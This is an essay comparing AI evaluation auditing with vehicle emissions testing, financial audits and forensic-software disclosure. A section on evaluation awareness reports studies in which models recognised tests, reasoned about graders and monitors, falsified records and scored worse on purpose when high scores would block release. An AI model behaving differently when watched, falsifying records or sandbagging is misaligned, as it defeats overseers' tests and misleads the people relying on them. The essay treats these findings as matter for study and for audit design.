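Since September 2017, new car models in the European Union have had to pass an on-road test as well as a laboratory one. The rules set permitted ranges for conditions such as temperature and altitude, and for the mix of city, rural and motorway driving. They do not prescribe an exact pattern of speeds. A manufacturer therefore knows what kind of driving the test will involve, but its software cannot identify the test by matching a fixed pattern. The first version of the test allowed 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides.

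Regulation (EU) 2018/858, which has applied since September 2020, added checks on vehicles already on the market. National authorities must test at least one vehicle for every 40,000 newly registered in their country the year before. The European Commission can run its own tests, order recalls across the Union and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per vehicle.

The regulation also lets recognised third parties test cars. They must have a legitimate interest in public safety or environmental protection and access to suitable test facilities. The Commission's implementing rules set out the detailed conditions. Manufacturers must supply the data needed for the tests, including the settings needed to reproduce the conditions of the approval test. A university team like West Virginia's could use this data to check whether a car still passes the original test, then drive it on the road and compare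 the results.

Third parties cannot order a recall, so their findings matter only if an authority acts on them. Grundler told the European Parliament that regulators need to test vehicles in use and need the power to enforce the rules afterwards. The American case supports his view. The university published its results in May 2014, but Volkswagen admitted the cheating only after regulators refused to approve its new cars.

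### Evidence that models recognise tests

Researchers can search a model's written reasoning for signs of evaluation awareness, such as a remark that the situation looks like a test. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a study of whether training could stop models from acting covertly against their instructions. Across 26 kinds of test, the training reduced the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent.

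The trained models often recognised that they were being tested. The researchers therefore altered the models' written reasoning to make this recognition more or less prominent. Models acted covertly less often when they were aware of the test than when they were not. The researchers could not rule out that some of the improvement came from the models noticing the tests. A re-run would probably have produced the same low rate of covert action without showing whether it did.

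In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) investigated where this awareness came from. They examined versions of o3 from a stage of reinforcement learning that aimed to improve its abilities, before any safety training. On tests of whether the model behaves as intended, the share of responses that mentioned being in such a test rose from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent, although training at this stage used no tests of that kind. On tests of ability, the share stayed at zero.

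They also measured a broader habit they call metagaming, in which a model reasons about how it might be graded or monitored, even though the task doesn't mention either. For example, it might reason about whether hidden checks will catch a shortcut in its code. Metagaming increased on both kinds of test. Longer reasoning does not explain the increase, because in one test metagaming rose steadily while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same.

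One of their experiments, like CARB's altered cycle, changed a single feature of the test. The model had to answer questions. In the first version it learned that scoring above a certain mark would prevent its release, and in the second that scoring below the mark would. Evaluation awareness rose during training only in the first version, where the model had a reason to do badly on purpose. A tester who used only the second version would have missed the rise.

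Later safety training had mixed effects. The table compares o3 at the end of reinforcement learning with the version OpenAI released, wherever Schoen and Nitishinskaya give figures for both.

| Test | Metagaming before | Metagaming after | Misbehaviour before | Misbehaviour after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records that show a breach of a limit, which the model may falsify | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
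| Questions on which a high score prevents release | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
| Programming task that nobody could complete | 62.1% | 58.3% | Not given | Not given |

The large improvement in the first row could mean that the model learned to keep honest records, or that it learned to stop writing down its thoughts about the test. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they cannot yet tell which. Their measurements also depend on recognising the model's vocabulary. During training, o3 began using words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whoever might be judging it, and the researchers found these only after extensive reading. The true rate of metagaming could therefore be higher than measured.

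Models occasionally reason about being tested in ordinary use too. Reviewers confirmed metagaming in about 0.03 per cent of responses in a sample of ChatGPT conversations, and in about 0.01 per cent of conversations in a sample of OpenAI's internal coding work. These rates come from different models and cannot be compared exactly with those above. But they are so much lower that a model's behaviour in tests that often prompt such reasoning may be a poor guide to its behaviour with customers.

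Suppose a model recognises 80 per cent of its test conversations as tests and never lies in those, but lies in 5 per cent of the rest. The test will show a lying rate of 1 per cent, and so will a re-run. If the model almost never suspects a test in ordinary use, customers will experience a rate close to 5 per cent.

### Where the comparison with Volkswagen fails

Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to cheat, but o3 could have learned to recognise tests without anyone at OpenAI intending it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya think that reasoning about graders may help a model earn rewards in many kinds of training. If so, other developers' models will probably learn it too. A law that only banned developers from installing a defeat device would therefore do little about the problem, because a developer could truthfully say that it had not installed one.

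This makes developers more sympathetic than Volkswagen, but it doesn't make their results more reliable. Developers also have reasons to want the truth, since a misleading test can lead them to release a model that embarrasses them or does serious harm. OpenAI, where Nitishinskaya works, published the findings about its own model. A developer is much harder to excuse if it knows that its model recognises a test and reports the score without saying so.

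The effect on the score is also less predictable. Volkswagen's software made the cars look cleaner, whereas a model that recognises a test may behave better, do badly on purpose, or behave no differently. In one of the tests, o3 reasoned increasingly about oversight during training, but it misbehaved about as often at the end as at the beginning. Evidence that a model recognised a test is therefore a reason to investigate the score, but it doesn't by itself show that the score is wrong, or in which direction.

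The cause is also harder to find in an AI model. Once Volkswagen had admitted what its software did, engineers could look for the instructions and work on replacing them. A model's behaviour comes from billions of numerical settings, and no single line of code causes the cheating. Training a model to stop mentioning tests may only teach it to hide that it recognises them.

AI testers also have no complete equivalent of testing a car on the open road. They can study records of ordinary use, where privacy rules allow, to see whether a model lies to customers. But they have to test for the most dangerous behaviour in simulations, which a capable model may recognise.

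### The case for tests the developer cannot predict

After the Volkswagen scandal, the EPA decided to keep its new tests secret. "We aren't going to tell them what these tests are," Grundler told reporters, according to Good Morning America. "They don't need to know." The Washington Times (2015) reported that he told Congress the agency was "going to be unpredictable".

Developers have some grounds to complain about secret tests. A developer cannot prepare a safe product without knowing what the examiner will measure, and it cannot show that the examiner made a mistake if it never sees the test. Such mistakes are a realistic worry, since FrontierMath's answer key contained some. An examiner could also keep changing the tests until a company it disliked failed.

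Car regulators responded by keeping the standard public and some of the tests secret. Manufacturers still knew the limits on nitrogen oxides, and the EPA could test cars only under conditions it could reasonably expect in normal driving. CARB said its enhanced testing would check cars against the emission levels to which they were originally certified. Secrecy prevented manufacturers only from tuning a car to a particular test, and they could still prepare by building one that stayed within the limits in normal use.

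This answer works less well for AI because the standards are less clear. A gram of nitrogen oxides is the same on a mountain road as in a laboratory, but a pass mark set for one group of tasks may not suit another. A developer could fairly object if an auditor changed the tasks and kept the old mark.

Auditors can avoid much of this difficulty by comparing closely matched versions of a test. An auditor might keep the task but remove details that make it look artificial, or reverse the consequences of a high score, as Schoen and Nitishinskaya did. If the model then behaves very differently, the change is a more likely cause than the task's difficulty. The auditor should still try several changes, since rewording can affect a score for reasons unrelated to recognising a test. Unannounced tests are also easier to defend when the standard, such as a promise that a model will not falsify records,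 does not depend on a particular set of tasks.

For a developer to exercise its right to contest a result, the auditor must disclose the test afterwards, even if it disclosed nothing beforehand. Volkswagen could read the university's report, repeat the measurements and offer its own explanation. An AI auditor could give the developer the tasks, transcripts and scoring once testing is over, and let it repeat the disputed parts before publication. The auditor would then have to write new variations for the next model, because the developer could train on the old ones. Writing them takes time and money, and the EPA also warned manufacturers that its extra tests could delay approval. But a developer that can examine the evidence afterwards has a much weaker case for seeing the tasks in advance.

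## How financial auditors repeat a company's own checks

In financial auditing, a company designs the checks on its own accounts, and an outside auditor judges whether they are good enough and repeats some of them. This arrangement appeals to advocates of AI auditing because it gives an outsider access to confidential records while leaving the company in charge of the checks. By contrast, Euro NCAP crash-tests cars itself, and American car regulators added their own tests in response to Volkswagen's cheating.

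### Seven ways of gathering evidence

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditors of companies listed in the United States. Its standard on audit evidence, *AS 1105*, describes seven procedures. The table gives an accounting example of each procedure and the nearest equivalent for an AI test. The AI equivalents are analogies and are not part of the standard. An international standard, ISA 500, covers audit evidence for auditors in many other countries.

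| Procedure | Accounting example | Nearest equivalent for an AI test |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Reading a signed approval form | Reading a test's transcripts |
| Observation | Watching staff count stock | Watching the developer's staff run a test |
| Inquiry | Asking a manager how she approves payments | Interviewing the team that designed the test |
| Confirmation | Getting a bank's written reply about a balance | Asking a cloud company how much computing the developer used |
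| Recalculation | Adding up an invoice again | Averaging the stored marks again |
| Reperformance | Comparing an invoice with the order again | Re-running the test |
| Analytical procedures | Checking whether sales and deliveries rose together | Comparing a score with the model's scores on similar tests |

The PCAOB's *AS 2201*, which covers audits of a company's internal controls, ranks four procedures by how much evidence they usually give that a control works. From least to most, they are inquiry, observation, inspection and reperformance. Inquiry is never enough by itself. Observation is limited because people may work differently while an auditor watches, much as an AI model may behave differently in a test. Inspection can show that a manager signed a document, but not that she read it. Reperformance ranks highest because the auditor repeats the work and checks whether the answer was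 right.

Auditors do not have to reperform every control. They combine procedures and look for stronger evidence where the risk is greater. METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report relied mainly on documents and questions to staff, which the PCAOB would call inspection and inquiry.

The PCAOB also warns auditors that more evidence of the same type cannot make up for that evidence's poor quality. CARB's laboratory tests of the Volkswagens illustrate the problem, since passing a predictable test three times was hardly better evidence than passing it once.

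### Who designs the controls and who designs the audit

An internal control is a procedure meant to prevent or catch errors and fraud in a company's accounts, such as a rule that a second person must approve large payments. The Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2019), an audit-industry publication, explains that management is responsible for reliable financial information, puts the controls in place, and evaluates them every year. The auditor then forms a separate opinion using the same recognised framework, so neither side can make up its own criteria.

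Auditors examine a control's design and its operation separately. A control is well designed if it would prevent or catch serious errors when competent people followed it exactly. It operates effectively if people follow it and have the authority and skill to do so. To judge the design, the auditor usually follows a transaction through the company's systems from beginning to end, questioning staff and reading documents. Reperformance mainly tests whether the control operates effectively.

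The auditor also decides which controls to test. Under the PCAOB's standard, she starts with the accounts, works out where a serious error could arise, and picks the controls meant to stop it. She must vary her tests from year to year so that the company cannot predict them. She may use work by the company's own staff if they are competent and objective, but not if they have little objectivity, however competent they are. By that rule, an auditor of an AI developer should not rely on a safety test run by staff whose bonuses depended on releasing the model.

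A company designs its own internal controls, and its auditor designs the audit. A developer's test for dangerous capabilities resembles an internal control, because the company uses it to stop an unsafe release. Brundage and colleagues' proposal for frontier AI auditing similarly compares safety measures to internal controls and system cards to financial statements. If AI audits worked this way, a developer could keep its test, while an auditor decided whether that test could catch a dangerous model and which parts of it to repeat.

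### One approval control, from design to opinion

A company might pay 6,000 invoices a year for more than $10,000 each, and require a manager to compare each invoice with the purchase order and the delivery record before approving payment.

The auditor first asks whether the rule that managers must approve large invoices would work if every manager followed it perfectly. She notices that an employee could avoid it by splitting an $18,000 invoice into two of $9,000. She could repeat thousands of approvals without finding this flaw, because the smaller invoices never reach a manager. The company shows her that its software flags split invoices. She tests the software and accepts the design.

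To draw a sample, the auditor next asks for a list of all 6,000 payments and checks it against the bank's records, since a payment missing from the list could not be sampled. She will rely on the control only if managers wrongly approve fewer than 5 per cent of payments, so she picks 60 at random. If she finds no errors among them, she can be 95 per cent confident that the true error rate is below 5 per cent.

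All 60 payments have a manager's signature, so inspection alone would find no errors. When the auditor compares the documents herself, she finds three payments where the manager approved an invoice price higher than the order price. Three errors in 60 is 5 per cent, but at the same level of confidence the true rate could be as high as about 12 per cent, or more than 700 payments.

If she had picked the 60 largest payments instead, she could not have projected the result onto the other 5,940 under the PCAOB's rules on evidence. The same limit applies to an auditor who repeats only selected AI test results, as the Frontier Model Forum suggests. Those re-runs can expose errors in the selected results, but they are weak evidence of how carefully the developer ran its other tests.

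The standard does not require a control to work perfectly, so the three errors do not automatically make this one ineffective. But when the auditor asks what happened, three managers in different departments tell her that they rarely open the purchase order, and she concludes that the control is not operating effectively.

She then has to judge how serious this is, based on how large an error the control could let through rather than on the $2,000 total of the three overpayments. Suppose an error in the accounts would matter to investors only if it reached $2 million. Each month, the finance department compares total payments with total orders and investigates any gap above $100,000. Even if it missed a gap just below that amount every month, the errors would total less than $1.2 million a year. The auditor tests this second control, finds that it works, and concludes that the company's controls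 are effective overall despite the faulty approvals.

Without the second control, she would probably find a material weakness, meaning a reasonable possibility that a serious error would get into the accounts unnoticed. If she finds just one, she must report that the company's controls are not effective, even if the accounts are correct. The company can avoid this by fixing the fault early enough for her to test the corrected control before the end of the year.

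### What an auditor can do if the company refuses

In some countries, auditors have a legal right to the evidence. In Britain, section 499 of the Companies Act 2006 gives a company's auditor access to its books, accounts and vouchers at all times. The auditor can also demand whatever information and explanations she thinks necessary from the company's officers and employees, including people who held those positions at the time in question. The main exception is legally privileged information, such as confidential advice from a lawyer.

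Section 501 of the Act (*Auditor's rights to information*) makes it a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, to knowingly or recklessly mislead an auditor about something important. Failing to answer an auditor promptly is also an offence, unless doing so was not reasonably practicable. The auditor can also ask a court for an injunction.

An auditor who could not get all the information she needed must say so in her report, according to the official explanatory notes to the *Companies Act 2006*. Section 507 of the Act makes it an offence to knowingly or recklessly leave that statement out, so a company cannot easily persuade its auditor to keep quiet about a refusal to provide information.

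The criminal penalties may have little effect in practice. *Tougher action must be taken against those who mislead auditors*, an opinion article from ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, argues that the law was flawed from the start and points to the lack of successful cases after recent scandals.

Auditors can also refuse to give the opinion the company wants. If an American company restricts an audit of its internal controls, the PCAOB requires the auditor to withdraw or disclaim an opinion, which means stating that she cannot give one. In an audit of the accounts, she may instead be able to give a qualified opinion, which means stating that the accounts are fair except for a particular matter. Investors and lenders may take either as a warning.

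This threat works because a listed company needs an audit report. An AI developer can usually release a model without an auditor's opinion, so it loses much less by refusing access. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses without good reason, and they cite the accounting standards on qualified opinions and disclaimers as precedents. Their proposal goes further than a disclaimer, in which the auditor states only that they could not find out enough to give an opinion. Some refusals will be legitimate, such as when a document would help someone steal a model, so the proposal also includes arbitration.

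### Whether this could replace a right to re-run AI tests

An auditor's power to withhold an opinion could largely substitute for a right to re-run tests, but only if the developer needed the opinion before releasing a model and the auditor could choose which tests to repeat. Without those conditions, the developer could refuse a re-run, accept a disclaimer and release the model anyway.

An accountant can repeat an invoice check with only the documents, but an AI auditor also needs the model, the harness and computing power. A law based on section 499, the British right of access, would have to name these explicitly. Brundage and colleagues include enough computing power for re-runs among the resources they think an auditor should receive.

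Only the appointed auditor has these powers. A university team like the one that tested the Volkswagens has no right to inspect a company's invoices, so outsiders have to rely on whoever supervises the auditor to catch careless work. In the United States, the PCAOB inspects a selection of audits and reports those in which it believes the auditor had too little evidence for the opinion.

Even the supervisor's results can be hard to interpret. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) describes a remarkable improvement between the 2024 and 2025 inspections of the largest accounting firms. Readers cannot tell from the share of faulty audits alone whether the auditors became much better or the inspectors became less demanding. Brundage and colleagues suggest a more direct check for AI, in which another auditor with the same access repeats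 the audit.

### Four levels of assurance for AI

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. They stressed that the cost estimates were very uncertain.

| Level | Length | Access | How the auditor checks the developer | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with some safeguards off, and limited internal information | Runs its own tests and interviews key staff, but relies heavily on the company's statements | $300,000 to $600,000 |
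| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more | Some view of the models' internal workings, samples of training and test logs, safety documents and staff from several departments | Repeats a sample of the company's evaluations and compares its policies with its practice | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data, and relevant staff and communications | Verifies every important part of the safety argument and monitors for changes | Several million dollars a year |
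| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, computer hardware and facilities, with inspections at short notice | Several independent teams look for deliberate deception | Several million dollars a year |

AAL-2 is the first level at which the auditor re-runs evaluations, to verify that the developer conducted them as described. The auditor also checks that the model it examined is the one the company uses. Brundage and colleagues expect an audit at this level to catch carelessness and selective reporting of favourable results. Such an audit could still miss problems outside the sample, undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud. The description of AAL-2 sets no sample size and no rule for when a different score counts as a discrepancy.

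An AAL-1 auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. Brundage and colleagues concede that this would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields, but they include it because it gives better evidence than self-assessment alone. They count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first examples. Calling this work an audit could mislead readers who expect something more thorough, but an auditor can prevent this by stating clearly what it took on trust.

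The proposal recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for the most capable AI systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It predicted that AAL-2 would be feasible by early to mid-2026 if developers and auditors invested in standard methods and ways to protect trade secrets. AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible and might take until 2027 even with heavy investment. OpenAI's embedded assessors have some of the access described for AAL-2, but the terms OpenAI published in November do not clearly allow them to repeat its evaluations.

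Completeness is harder to establish for an AI company than for the company with 6,000 invoices. An auditor can compare a list of payments with bank records, but there is no comparable outside record of a developer's evaluations. Brundage and colleagues suggest comparing the computing power a company used with the work it declared. At AAL-3, this could expose a large undisclosed training run. Evaluations use far less computing power, so unreported ones would be much harder to catch this way, and detecting small hidden jobs is a goal only at AAL-4.

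An audit can also be right about one system and still mislead people about the company. A developer may have a well-controlled public product and a more dangerous model that only its staff can use. A customer's version may have different filters or tools from the version the auditor tested. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its security and how it makes decisions. Several of the proposal's contributors work for organisations that assess AI models, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have an interest in wider auditing. But the proposal states what each level would miss, which makes it easier for a sceptical reader to judge.

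### Accounting has standards that AI lacks

Financial auditors can rely on settled rules for much of their work. They measure errors in money, and they judge controls using the same framework as the company. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that no universally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria exist for auditing advanced AI. Experts also don't agree on how much a model must change before an earlier audit stops being valid.

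This is a serious problem for the comparison, because an AI auditor who had to use the same criteria as management might have to accept the developer's own pass mark. In OpenAI's case, that could mean accepting a "holistic" judgement whose thresholds the company did not explain to METR. But if auditors set their own criteria, as Brundage and colleagues want, they could reach different conclusions about the same model, and a developer could hire the most lenient. As remedies, the proposal suggests standard contract terms, a body like the PCAOB that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and measurements of how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence.

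AI tests give less stable results than invoice checks because two runs of the same test can differ by chance, even when both are done honestly. Two careful auditors checking an invoice should agree, since the price either matches the order or doesn't. A standard for AI audits would have to allow for chance variation between runs.

Financial auditing still has weaknesses despite its settled standards. Brundage and colleagues note that PCAOB inspectors have repeatedly raised concerns about auditors who follow procedures mechanically and risk missing larger problems. Auditors also have a weak record of detecting deliberate deception, and they promise only "reasonable assurance", though the public tends to believe that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud. An AI standard written too early could have the same faults and take years to change, while the models change within months.

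The lack of standards is a good reason to give an AI auditor's opinion less weight than a financial auditor's, but a much weaker reason to refuse re-runs. An auditor can check whether a developer's reported score is repeatable even if no one agrees on what score is safe. Standards matter more when the auditor judges whether the test measured the right danger or whether the company should release the model.

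### Who pays the auditor

Companies usually pay the financial auditors who check their accounts, and the best-known warning about this is Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. According to Brundage and colleagues, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $27 million for consulting and $25 million for auditing. The consulting meant that Andersen could audit work it had helped to design, and its internal incentives favoured keeping clients happy. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) say in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that when signs of fraud appeared, Andersen ignored them to avoid upsetting a valuable client.

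The Sarbanes–Oxley Act, passed after the Enron scandal, created the PCAOB and reduced some of the conflicts between consulting and auditing. But separating the two could not have removed Andersen's dependence on Enron, because Andersen would still have risked losing a client that paid it $25 million for auditing.

Both problems could arise in AI. An organisation that helps a developer build a safety test has a reason to defend that test later. OpenAI developed some of its scheming scenarios with Apollo Research, which now assesses whether OpenAI's evaluations elicit a form of scheming. If OpenAI relies on those scenarios, Apollo will be reviewing some of its own work. Brundage and colleagues want auditing firms to keep auditing strictly separate from consulting and to disclose their financial ties. They also propose waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and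 a ban on lead auditors directly owning shares in the company they audit.

These rules are harder to apply in a small field. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on safety assessment of advanced AI at specialist organisations. Many of the experts own shares in developers, so a ban on shareholders could leave too few auditors. The proposal would let shareholders do limited technical work if they disclosed their holdings. Other fields often limit the fees from a single client to 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's total, but an auditor with five equal clients would get 20 per cent from each.

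OpenAI's policy is to pay assessors regardless of their findings. This rules out a direct reward for a favourable report, but an assessor may still worry about getting the next contract. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest seeking other sources of funding, such as insurers, regulators, business customers or an industry levy. At AAL-3, they would require someone other than the audited company to pay. They do not recommend a particular system, because few studies have tested the alternatives.

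Insurers are an attractive choice because they have a financial reason to want accurate information about risk. But some insurers exclude harm from AI. Those that cover it limit how much they will pay, so they may care less than the public about a disaster whose cost far exceeds that limit.

Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund that would choose and pay the assessors. AI companies might contribute 0.05 per cent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. In July 2025, that would have been roughly $10 million to $50 million for each of the largest companies, similar to the average audit fee for a large American listed company. An independent non-profit would run the fund, partly to address the antitrust concerns that arise when competitors pool money. Assessors would also have to change companies after a set period.

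The fund would weaken the link between a favourable report and the next payment, but the industry could still influence the fund. Koivula and Tlaie want the developers' Frontier Model Forum to help start it and provide the first money. The fund would also define who qualifies as an assessor and approve evaluation methods, with advice from industry, universities and non-profits. If developers had too much say over the approved methods, they would regain some control over the design of the tests. The basis for contributions would also need work, since a developer that rents its computing may record little of the cost as capital spending.

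Assessors depend on developers for access as well as payment. Brundage and colleagues point out that assessors may avoid critical findings for fear of losing access to future models. An assessor paid by the fund would still need the developer to provide the next model, and rotation would not help if developers could refuse assessors with a reputation for being strict. Koivula and Tlaie recognise part of this problem and want assessors to have sufficient access and a protected way to report interference, with penalties for companies that retaliate.

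## State v. Pickett: a defendant's access to DNA software

Companies usually choose and pay their auditors. In a criminal trial, however, the person who wants to check a company's software may be a defendant whose freedom depends on its output, and a judge can order the prosecution to hand over what the defense needs. Corey Pickett, charged with murder in New Jersey, asked for the source code of TrueAllele, a DNA program. An appeal court ruled for him in February 2021, although most courts elsewhere have refused such requests.

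*State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), a ruling by the Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey, describes the case against Pickett. In April 2017, two police officers in Jersey City saw two men fire into a crowd, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. They arrested Pickett and Jonathan Ferrara a few blocks away, and police found a revolver and a ski mask along Pickett's route. Analysts using conventional DNA methods linked Pickett to the mask but could not interpret the samples from the guns, so the prosecution sent the data to Cybergenetics, which makes the DNA software TrueAllele. The program linked Pickett to the revolver and the mask, and did not link Ferrara to anything.

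### How TrueAllele interprets a mixture

A forensic laboratory copies the DNA in a sample at a fixed set of locations and measures the lengths of the fragments, which appear as peaks on a chart. Each person has two genetic variants at each location, one from each parent. DNA from one person therefore produces at most two peaks per location, which an analyst can compare directly with a suspect's.

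A mixture of DNA from three people may contain up to six variants at a location, and some may overlap. The process of copying the DNA also creates false peaks. In a very small sample, a real variant may be missing, or a stray fragment from elsewhere may appear. Analysts often cannot tell how many people contributed.

TrueAllele tries a huge number of combinations of DNA profiles and calculates how well each would explain the peaks. It then reports a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observed data if the suspect contributed, divided by the probability if an unrelated person did. A ratio of 1,000 means that the data are 1,000 times as probable if the suspect contributed, not that the odds of his guilt are 1,000 to one.

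Small modelling choices can have large effects because the program multiplies ratios from many locations. If 20 independent locations each give a ratio of 3, the combined ratio is about 3.5 billion. If a slightly different assumption lowered each ratio to 2.5, the combined ratio would be about 91 million. The first figure is about 38 times the second, though both would sound overwhelming to a jury.

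A breathalyser reading can be compared with a blood test, as the Appellate Division noted, but a likelihood ratio for a crime-scene sample has no true value to compare it with. Testers can still check many ratios together. If the ratios are right, people who did not contribute to a sample should get a ratio of 1,000 or more in at most one comparison in 1,000. Checking ratios in the billions this way would take an enormous number of comparisons.

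### Studies, software and source code

New Jersey's criminal courts at the time used the Frye test, under which a judge admits a new scientific method only if the relevant scientific community generally accepts it. The prosecution called Mark Perlin, who co-founded Cybergenetics and wrote TrueAllele's code. He testified for two days in 2019, and the prosecution submitted fifteen exhibits, including binders of validation studies and earlier rulings. Before cross-examining him, Pickett's new lawyers asked for TrueAllele's source code, the other software it relied on, and records of its design, testing, bugs and changes.

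The prosecution thought the 36 validation studies were enough. They tested the program on mixtures made in a laboratory and on samples from real cases. Seven had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, but Perlin was an author of six and had advised on the seventh. Upturn, a non-profit that filed a brief supporting Pickett, pointed out that the version used in his case was newer than every study the prosecution cited. Those studies could not have caught any error introduced by a later change to the code.

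The defence could also have run the program, because Cybergenetics let people test it online without buying it. Pickett's expert could have tried it on mixtures whose contributors he knew. He could also have analysed the same data several times to test the defence's claim that successive runs could give vastly different ratios. The prosecution complained that he had never explained why he would not do this. The complaint was fair, because these tests would have given the court some evidence about TrueAllele itself.

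The defence mainly wanted to know whether the code carries out the method that Cybergenetics has published, and running the program would not have answered that. *Declaration of Dr. Mats Heimdahl and Dr. Jeanna Matthews* (2020), written for a federal case, called TrueAllele a "black box" that takes in information and produces a result. In their brief for Pickett, the two computer scientists argued that correct results on some samples do not guarantee correct results on others, because a fault may affect only unusual data. Someone who can read the code can look for the conditions that trigger a fault and design a test for them.

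Pickett's expert, the systems engineer Nathaniel Adams, asked to inspect the code, build a working program from it and run that program.

### Eight and a half years with a pen

Cybergenetics first offered to let an expert read the code at a time and place the company chose, with a company representative watching and a video camera recording. He could take handwritten notes but would have to hand them over afterwards. Any breach would bring an automatic $1 million penalty.

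During the negotiations, the prosecution dropped several conditions, including the surrender of notes and some significant fees, and offered to hold the inspection at its own office. It kept the supervision, the ban on copying or photographing the code, and the $1 million penalty, which would apply even to a negligent breach. It also wanted the defence to carry $3 million of liability insurance.

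Adams objected that he could not document his findings properly by hand, consult biology or statistics specialists by email during the inspection, or compile and run the code. TrueAllele has about 170,000 lines of code, and Perlin estimated that a person reading ten lines an hour would need about eight and a half years to read it all. Perlin presumably meant that reading the code was pointless, but the appeal judges took his estimate as proof that the access offered was inadequate.

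The defence proposed that Cybergenetics supply a secure computer on which Adams could use the software he needed and copy relevant lines for his report. Under the proposal, nobody with a stake in competing software could see the material, and anyone who wilfully broke the terms would face civil and criminal sanctions.

The trial judge, Patrick Arre, refused the request in June 2020. He reasoned that TrueAllele had been thoroughly tested and that the defence could already view the code and take notes (*State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett, Jonathan Ferrara, and William Conyers*, Superior Court of New Jersey, 2020).

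### Why the appeal court ordered disclosure

The Appellate Division began with the constitutional right to present a complete defence. A defendant needs the "raw materials" for that defence, and Pickett's lawyers could not meaningfully cross-examine Perlin about software that only his company had seen. The trial judge also needed the information to decide whether the evidence was reliable enough for a jury.

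The court accepted that the code was a trade secret, but a defendant in New Jersey can obtain a trade secret if he shows sufficient need for it. The judges said a trial court should consider whether the request has a rational basis, including expert support; how specific it is; how the court could protect the company's property; and anything else particular to the case. In an earlier case about ballistics software, the same court had found a request premature because no expert had explained why the defence needed the algorithms. In Pickett, Adams had written a 24-page explanation and identified the documents he wanted.

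The validation studies did not remove the defendant's need for access to the software. A 2016 report by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology had called for scientists unconnected with the developer to check both the method and whether the software carries it out correctly. Nobody had done the second check for TrueAllele. The court also counted computer science among the relevant scientific communities, so acceptance by DNA analysts alone might not satisfy the Frye test.

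Eighteen other courts had refused to order a review of TrueAllele's code. The judges called these rulings a "house of cards" because many of them relied on a 2012 Pennsylvania decision. The Pennsylvania court had accepted Perlin's view that validation studies were the best test of the code, without mentioning that he had taken part in both studies it cited.

The judges' answer to the trade-secret objection was a protective order, in which a court sets the conditions for access and can punish anyone who breaks them. They noted that courts routinely require disclosure of source code in commercial lawsuits under such orders. The model order used by a federal court in northern California, which handles some of the most valuable patent cases in the world, contains no automatic financial penalty. The judges left the exact terms to the trial judge but told him to order disclosure of the code and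 related documents.

This part of the reasoning is persuasive. The Attorney General's lawyer conceded at the hearing that disclosure would not harm the prosecution, and both sides had already accepted some inspection. They disagreed about the conditions, which a judge can set more fairly than either side could.

### How errors in other programs came to light

The court also relied on faults in other forensic software. In 2008, New Jersey's Supreme Court ordered the maker of a breathalyser to disclose its code, and outside reviewers found significant errors. New York City's medical examiner developed a DNA program called the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), which laboratories used in thousands of prosecutions. After a federal judge ordered its disclosure, reviewers found that FST sometimes dropped DNA locations from its calculation without warning to the user, which led it to overestimate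 the likelihood of guilt.

Such a rule could mislead. If the evidence at one location favours the defendant, with a ratio of 0.1, leaving it out makes the final ratio ten times as large. Running FST again on the same data would give the same inflated number.

The court's third example was STRmix, TrueAllele's main competitor. Relying on a newspaper report, the judges said that independent analysts had reviewed STRmix's code and found that it gave false results in 60 cases. The court acknowledged in a footnote that the original and recalculated ratios appeared to be the same.

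The prosecution asked the state's Supreme Court to hear an appeal, and the Attorney General supported the request. *Brief and Appendix on Behalf of the Attorney General Amicus Curiae*, by a deputy attorney general, Schwartz, makes the best case against disclosure. She argued that the Frye test requires general acceptance, whereas the lower court had in effect asked the prosecution to prove TrueAllele infallible. Some other courts had heard Adams testify in person before deciding that they did not need the code. Nebraska's Supreme Court had also found ten validation studies in which Perlin took no part.

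Defendants had benefited from TrueAllele too. In Georgia, a man convicted of a 1977 killing won a new trial after the program excluded him as a source of DNA on items used to tie up the victim. If a court rejected TrueAllele's results because Cybergenetics withheld the code, Ferrara would lose evidence in his favour as well.

Schwartz's most damaging point was that testing, not "blind" reading of code, had uncovered the errors in DNA software. She attached a response in which STRmix (2021) complained that the court and several briefs supporting Pickett had got its history wrong. STRmix said its team had found three of 14 coding faults by investigating unusual results and the other eleven by separately recalculating the program's intermediate steps. Outsiders had inspected the code three times and missed faults. In some 20,000 cases in South Australia and New Zealand, a fault had taken effect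 22 times and had never materially changed a result.

She also disputed the account of FST. The medical examiner's office said it had replaced the program to keep up with changing FBI standards, and a state committee found no merit in the complaints about FST's science. According to an article she cited, testers had rediscovered FST's undocumented rule and then confirmed it in the code.

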